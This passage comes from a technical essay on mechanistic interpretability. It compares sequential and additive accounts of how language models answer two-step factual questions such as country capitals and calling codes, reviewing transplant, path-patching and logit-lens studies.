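In one respect, though, the language experiments are more convincing than the comparison of capitals with calling codes. English, German and French share an alphabet, so a head that detects only the form of the next token, such as whether it is a digit, couldn't easily account for switches between them.

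Choosing between an antonym and a synonym is more like choosing between a capital and a calling code than choosing an output language is, because it changes which answer is correct, not just the language it is given in. In the antonym example, the requested operation works partly by directing the heads that read "small". If requests for capitals work similarly, some heads will combine the country with the output concept, and the clean division in the image model won't fully apply to them.

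## Whether the answer is built from the intermediate entity or reached directly

The transplants in Gemma-2-27B indicate that some heads carry the country, but they don't show how the model gets from the country to "Ottawa". Some components might supply Canada, and later ones might map Canada to its capital. The model might instead add two separate contributions, one that raises the scores of everything connected with Canada and one that raises the scores of all capitals, so that "Ottawa" gets the highest total. Or it might answer directly, through a learned association between Oshawa and Ottawa that doesn't involve Canada.

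Unlike the additive account, the direct account is hard to reconcile with the transplants, because a stored link between Nagoya University and 81 contains nothing that would make "Tokyo" the answer to a different prompt.

### How a sum passes the transplant test

Suppose the recipient prompt asks for the capital for Oshawa and the donor prompt asks for the calling code for Nagoya University. In this table of invented logits, one component responds only to the country and another only to the requested type:

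| | Ottawa | Tokyo | 1 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country component, Canada | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer-type component, capital | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before the swap | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Country component, Japan | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total after the swap | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

After the swap, the type-corrected answer, "Tokyo", ranks first. The effect is 200% by Hong and colleagues' measure, because "Ottawa" has gone from leading by 6 points to trailing by 6. But nothing in this example looks up the capital of Japan. The country component also gives "Tokyo" 6 points in the donor run, where "81" ranks higher with 12.

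Swapping the answer-type component instead would put "1" first, as expected of an output-concept head. The similarity maps would also match those predicted by the sequential account, because each component's output depends on only one of the two factors.

The model's low confidence in answers of the wrong type doesn't count against the additive account either. In the donor run, the logit for "Tokyo" is 6 below the logit for "81", so the probability of "Tokyo" is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, of the probability of "81". A component can raise the logit for "Tokyo" considerably in a prompt about calling codes even if the model remains unlikely to print it.

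### Additive recall of single facts

The additive account comes from research on one-step recall. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each head adds directly to the logits, and split that amount by the token the information came from. If a head at position $i$ attends to token $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$, that token's share of the logits is

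$$A_{ij}\, W_U W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if, averaged over the prompts for one relation, it gets more than ten times as much of its support for the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the words that state the relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and the heads in between are mixed heads. Subject heads raise the same attributes whichever relation is in the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In prompts for a country, relation heads raise much the same country names whatever the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance didn't fall on average.

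The rankings of wrong answers are consistent with this account. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" came first, followed by "Albania", a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and "Rome", the city where it stands. After "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", "CBE", an honour he received, ranked 31st among roughly 50,000 tokens.

By their definition, recall is additive if several components each raise the correct answer directly, differ in their effects on the other answers, and together favour the correct answer even where one of them alone would not. Their toy example is a model that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. So 12 scores 0.5 and 8 scores −0.5, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. They suggest that training may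 favour such sums because a few shallow circuits are easier to learn than a chain of dependent steps. Wrong answers also receive a small amount of support, but this does little harm once the model converts logits into probabilities.

Head 2 of layer 17 in their model is close to what an additive account of the Oshawa puzzle needs. It raises the logits of various facts about a country, including its currency and cities. If a similar head in Gemma 2 received "Canada", it would raise the logit of "Ottawa" even without a request for a capital.

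But the method detects only direct contributions to the logits, so it would overlook a head whose output matters because a later component transforms it. In the sequential account, the country affects the answer in this way, so additive contributions are not evidence that a sequence is absent. Chughtai and colleagues also describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy, and their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They leave multi-step recall open, but suggest that additivity might explain how a model can complete "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" in a single pass. I would treat that as a hypothesis, since Hong and colleagues don't report testing it on their puzzles.

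### Telling a sum from a sequence

One test is whether the effect of the country depends on the requested type. Let $\ell(B,C)$ be the logit of "Tokyo" when the swapped heads supply country $B$ and the examples request type $C$. The interaction between the two is

$$I = \left[\ell(\text{Japan},\text{capital}) - \ell(\text{Canada},\text{capital})\right] - \left[\ell(\text{Japan},\text{code}) - \ell(\text{Canada},\text{code})\right]$$

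With the invented logits above, $I$ is (12 − 6) − (6 − 0) = 0, because a pure sum gives "Tokyo" the same boost in both kinds of prompt. Under the sequential account, supplying Japan should raise the logit for "Tokyo" much more in capital prompts than in calling-code prompts. Increases of 6 and 1, for example, would make $I$ equal 5. The model rescales its final vector before computing logits, so even a pure sum wouldn't give exactly zero, but a large value would be hard to explain by addition. Hong and colleagues already ran swaps into calling-code prompts, but scored the calling code there. Scoring "Tokyo" as well would provide the calling-code term of the formula.

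A second test is path patching, which changes a head's output only for chosen later components. A head's output can affect the answer directly, by staying in the residual stream and entering the final logits, and indirectly, through later heads and MLPs that read it. A researcher could insert the donor's "Japan" only where later components read the head's output and keep the original "Canada" in the final sum. If "Tokyo" rises, later components are using the country. The reverse experiment puts "Japan" in the final sum and keeps "Canada" where later components read the output. If "Tokyo" rises in this case, the head was adding to the score for "Tokyo" directly.

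Path patching alone can't show whether the model reaches the answer through a sequence of steps or by summing separate contributions. An MLP could respond to Japan by raising "Tokyo", "81" and "yen" together, whatever the examples request. The effect would then pass through a later component, as in a sequence, but the model would still choose the capital by summing. The indirect path would be strong and the interaction near zero, so a researcher needs to measure both.

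In their published transplants, Hong and colleagues let everything after the swapped heads run normally, so their results combine the two routes. The graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to separating them because it traces links between features. But the features for Texas and for "say a capital" both raise the logit for "Austin", which would also happen if the model just added their separate effects.

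### When the model resolves the first step

Earlier research focused on whether and when models form the intermediate entity. Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they checked whether an internal score for "Stevie Wonder" was higher with this prompt than with one about the singer of "Thriller". The score was higher in about 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%. For the second step, they artificially raised the score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60% of cases.

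Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. However, given their individual rates of 0.7 and 0.6, they would be expected to coincide in 42% of cases if the two steps were independent. Results varied widely across the 52 combinations of relations. For up to 23% of these combinations, the evidence for the full pathway was present in more than 80% of prompts. The evidence for the first step grew with model size, while the evidence for the second stayed about the same.

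Biran and colleagues looked at where and when the entities appear. With Patchscopes, they searched for the intermediate entity and the answer in every layer, both at the last token of the source entity and at the last token of the prompt. This table gives the average layer at which each first became readable in questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | Number of layers | Intermediate entity, at the source | Intermediate entity, at the end | Answer, at the end |
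|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the intermediate entity appeared at the source's position before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt, as the sequential account predicts. But in three of the models, the answer became readable at the end earlier, on average, than the intermediate entity did there. This may not mean much, because the method recovered the answer more often than the intermediate entity, so the two averages cover different questions. It could also mean that the model sometimes computes the answer at the source's position and then moves it to the end. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before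 "Imagine", so everything needed to compute the answer is available at that point.

Biran and colleagues proposed that models fail when they resolve the first step too late, after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they ran a prompt, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and continued from there, which gave the model extra layers to work with. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

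That range is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, since a question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and some might produce the right answer by luck. A useful comparison would be how often at least one of the 496 produces a particular wrong answer of the right type. The timing evidence is also mixed. The intermediate entity appeared at the source about three layers later in failed questions than in correct ones in Llama 3 8B, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

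### Answers that stop at the intermediate entity

Work from 2025 onwards has gone further into why models fail, which tasks involve an intermediate entity at all, and which heads deliver it. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, changed the order of the words. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the relations come after the source entity, so the model can't prepare the answer at Mozart's name. They tested 568 such chains in Llama 2 7B in which all three entities were people, and compared how the model ranked three candidates:

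| Candidate | What it answers | Share of cases in which it ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold | Mozart's mother's spouse | 52.3% |
| Maria | Mozart's mother | 42.4% |
| Constanze | Mozart's spouse | 5.3% |

So when the model was wrong, it usually answered with the intermediate entity. To find out why, they traced which layers and positions contributed to the prediction. When the model answered "Maria", the upper layers at the word "mother" contributed much more than in the correct cases. A transformer processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its state at "mother" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows, and the upper layers there already promote "Maria" as the output. When a late layer at the end of the prompt reads that state, it receives a strong signal to output "Maria" along with the information about her.

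This partly supports the idea that the first step comes too late, since few layers remain after layer 28 of 32 to get from Maria to her husband. But Yu and colleagues find that those layers still raise "Leopold". They raise "Maria" more, so the model fails because the two answers compete, not because it lacks the knowledge.

The result also matters for the additive account, because a sum makes it hard to separate an intermediate entity from an answer of the same type. A component that raises the scores of people's names raises "Maria" and "Leopold" alike. The separation is easier in the Oshawa puzzle, where a component for capitals favours "Ottawa" over "Canada". If models rely heavily on sums, they should stop at the intermediate entity more often when it shares a type with the answer. Shared types can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes stop there even when the types differ,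 as Gemma-3-4B-it did when it answered "Florida" for Tampa. Comparing error rates on matched sets of questions would show how much shared types contribute.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues added a mechanism that lets lower layers attend to the higher-layer states of other positions. With it, a one-layer transformer trained on arithmetic matched a two-layer one, and four existing language models became more accurate on five reasoning datasets. These gains fit the explanation that information arrives too late, but extra computation can also help a model for other reasons.

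### Tasks with no visible intermediate entity

Models may solve some two-step tasks without using the intermediate entity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) assembled 18 tasks that a person could solve in two steps, $y = g(f(x))$. They include landmark to country to capital, as in the puzzles for Gemma 2, along with translation, arithmetic and facts about books, songs and companies. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and no description of the task, to avoid steering the model towards working in steps. The Yang and Biran prompts, which spell out both relations, may steer the model that way.

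Their main analysis covers Llama 3 3B and only the cases in which the model got both single steps and the combined question right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such cases. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into scores for words as if it came from the last layer. At every layer, they recorded the intermediate entity's best reciprocal rank across the tokens from the source entity to the end of the prompt. Their indicator was the highest of these values over all layers.

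| Task | Example | Sign of the intermediate entity |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | Strong in nearly every case |
| Film, director, birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | Absent in nearly every case |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | Varies widely between cases |

Over all 12 tasks, 82% of the cases had a value either below 0.1 (never in the top ten) or of at least 0.5 (first or second at some point), so most were clearly one kind or the other. In four other models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, this share ranged from 77% to 85%. The model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to the indicator ($r^2 = 0.22$), so the model can apparently answer well with or without a visible intermediate entity.

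Failing to detect an intermediate entity doesn't show that the model has no representation of it, however. The indicator is based only on the first token of a name, which for Martin Scorsese is "Martin", and a model could represent the director well without making "Martin" a likely next word. Countries are easier to detect because their names are often a single token. Biran and colleagues found that they could use Patchscopes to read the intermediate entity in early layers where the logit lens couldn't detect it. But Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a different kind of patchscope and got broadly similar results, which makes a simple failure of the logit lens a less likely explanation.

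Detecting the intermediate entity with the logit lens doesn't establish that the model computes it first and then builds the answer from it. Under the additive account, a component that raises the logits of all tokens related to Canada would raise "Canada" too, so the logit lens would still detect it.

They also ran a causal check that is close to the type-corrected transplant. The recipient prompt asks for the Spanish word for the opposite of $x$, and the donor prompt asks for the German word for the opposite of $x'$. They copied one residual-stream vector into the recipient from where the donor's intermediate word was most visible. On average, the score of the recipient's own answer fell by 0.95. The score of the Spanish word for the donor's opposite rose by 0.20, which suggests that the vector carried the intermediate word. The score of the donor's own German answer rose by 0.24, which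 suggests that the vector also carried the request for German or the finished German word, as expected of a whole residual-stream vector. The effects were smaller on the company tasks, but within those tasks they were larger where the intermediate entity was visible than where it wasn't.

### Embedding geometry and direct computation

To explain the difference between tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick turned to the vectors at the two ends of the model. The embedding $e(x)$ is the vector with which a word enters the network, and the unembedding $u(y)$ is the vector that determines the score of $y$ as the next token. Older word-vector models are known for regularities in which a single offset leads from many countries to their capitals. They tested whether a whole two-step task follows such an offset, or translation:

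$$e(x) + t \approx u(y)$$

Here $t$ is the same for every example of the task. They fitted it on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between the two sides on the rest. Across the tasks, the intermediate entity was less visible when the fit was better ($r^2 = 0.65$). In the four other models, $r^2$ was between 0.61 and 0.75. They hypothesize that training gives the model a ready-made mapping for some tasks, which it applies directly, and that the model works in steps when it has no such mapping.

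With only 12 tasks, the 95% interval for an $r^2$ of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the tasks aren't independent, since three of them begin by finding an opposite. Using the patchscope to detect the intermediate entity lowered $r^2$ to 0.30. The fit for the second step alone also predicted fairly well ($r^2 = 0.51$), while the fit for the first step was almost useless (0.02).

The measure of fit can also be high when the translation doesn't identify the right answer. If the unembeddings of all birth years have a large part in common, a translation that reproduced only that part would fit every year well. A shared part can hide differences in raw similarity maps in the same way. Llama 3's tokeniser makes this worse because it splits 1942 into "194" and "2", and the analysis uses only the first token, which is the same for every year in the 1940s. The film task may therefore look like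 a good translation partly because its answers resemble one another. Shuffling the answers among the test examples and subtracting the remaining similarity would correct for this, much as control tasks do for probes.

Even if the correlation survives that correction, it would show only which tasks could be solved with the translation, not that the model uses it. A stronger test would remove the direction $t$ from the model's vectors and check whether accuracy falls more on tasks without a visible intermediate entity.

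### The number of examples and the size of the model

For the geography puzzles, the evidence that the model uses an intermediate entity is stronger when the prompt contains more examples. Swapping the layer 24 pair in Gemma-2-27B had a weak effect with two examples and a strong one with 20, although the pair's outputs separated the countries in both cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that as the number of examples grows, the model gradually comes to solve the puzzles mainly by working through the country.

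This pattern gives some support to the sequential account over the additive one. With two examples, the request for a capital is presumably weak, which would reduce the answer-type component in the additive table from 6 to perhaps 1. The country component would still give "Tokyo" its full 6 points after the swap, so "Tokyo" should rise well up the ranking, along with other words connected with Japan. Instead, it often stayed around 1,000th or lower. Under the sequential account, Japan alone would do little for "Tokyo" until something requested a capital. But the heads may also write shorter vectors when there are few examples, which would weaken the effect under either account. Comparing the rise in the logit of "Tokyo" with 2 and 20 examples, after matching the vectors' lengths, would remove that uncertainty.

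Model size also matters, though perhaps not in a simple way. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured, on four of their tasks, how often models fail a combined question after answering both single steps correctly. The failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but the largest did no better than the 70-billion model. Models that write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

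Gemma-2-2B, in which Hong and colleagues found weaker and noisier heads, also had much lower and very uneven accuracy with 20 examples:

| Source entity | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.67% | 47.5% |
| Landmark | 66.67% | 23.33% |
| University | 25.83% | 57.5% |

They think the noisier heads probably explain the lower accuracy, and conjecture that larger models have more specialised components. The table only partly fits that explanation. If the model first identified the country, with a success rate $p_S$ that depends on the kind of source, and then found the answer, with a success rate $q_C$ that depends on the requested type, its accuracy would be $p_S\, q_C$. The ratio of the two columns would then be the same in every row, but it is about 1.5 for cities, 2.9 for landmarks and 0.4 for universities.

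For universities, the model gives the right calling code more than twice as often as the right capital, so a failure to identify the country can't be the main problem with capitals. The examples in a university-and-capital prompt look like pairs of universities and cities, so the model may be answering with the city where the university is. Sorting the wrong answers would show whether it does. Repeating the transplants on only the prompts that the small model answers correctly would also help. If its heads have much stronger effects there, the weak average reflects how often the small model uses the country rather than how well its heads represent it.
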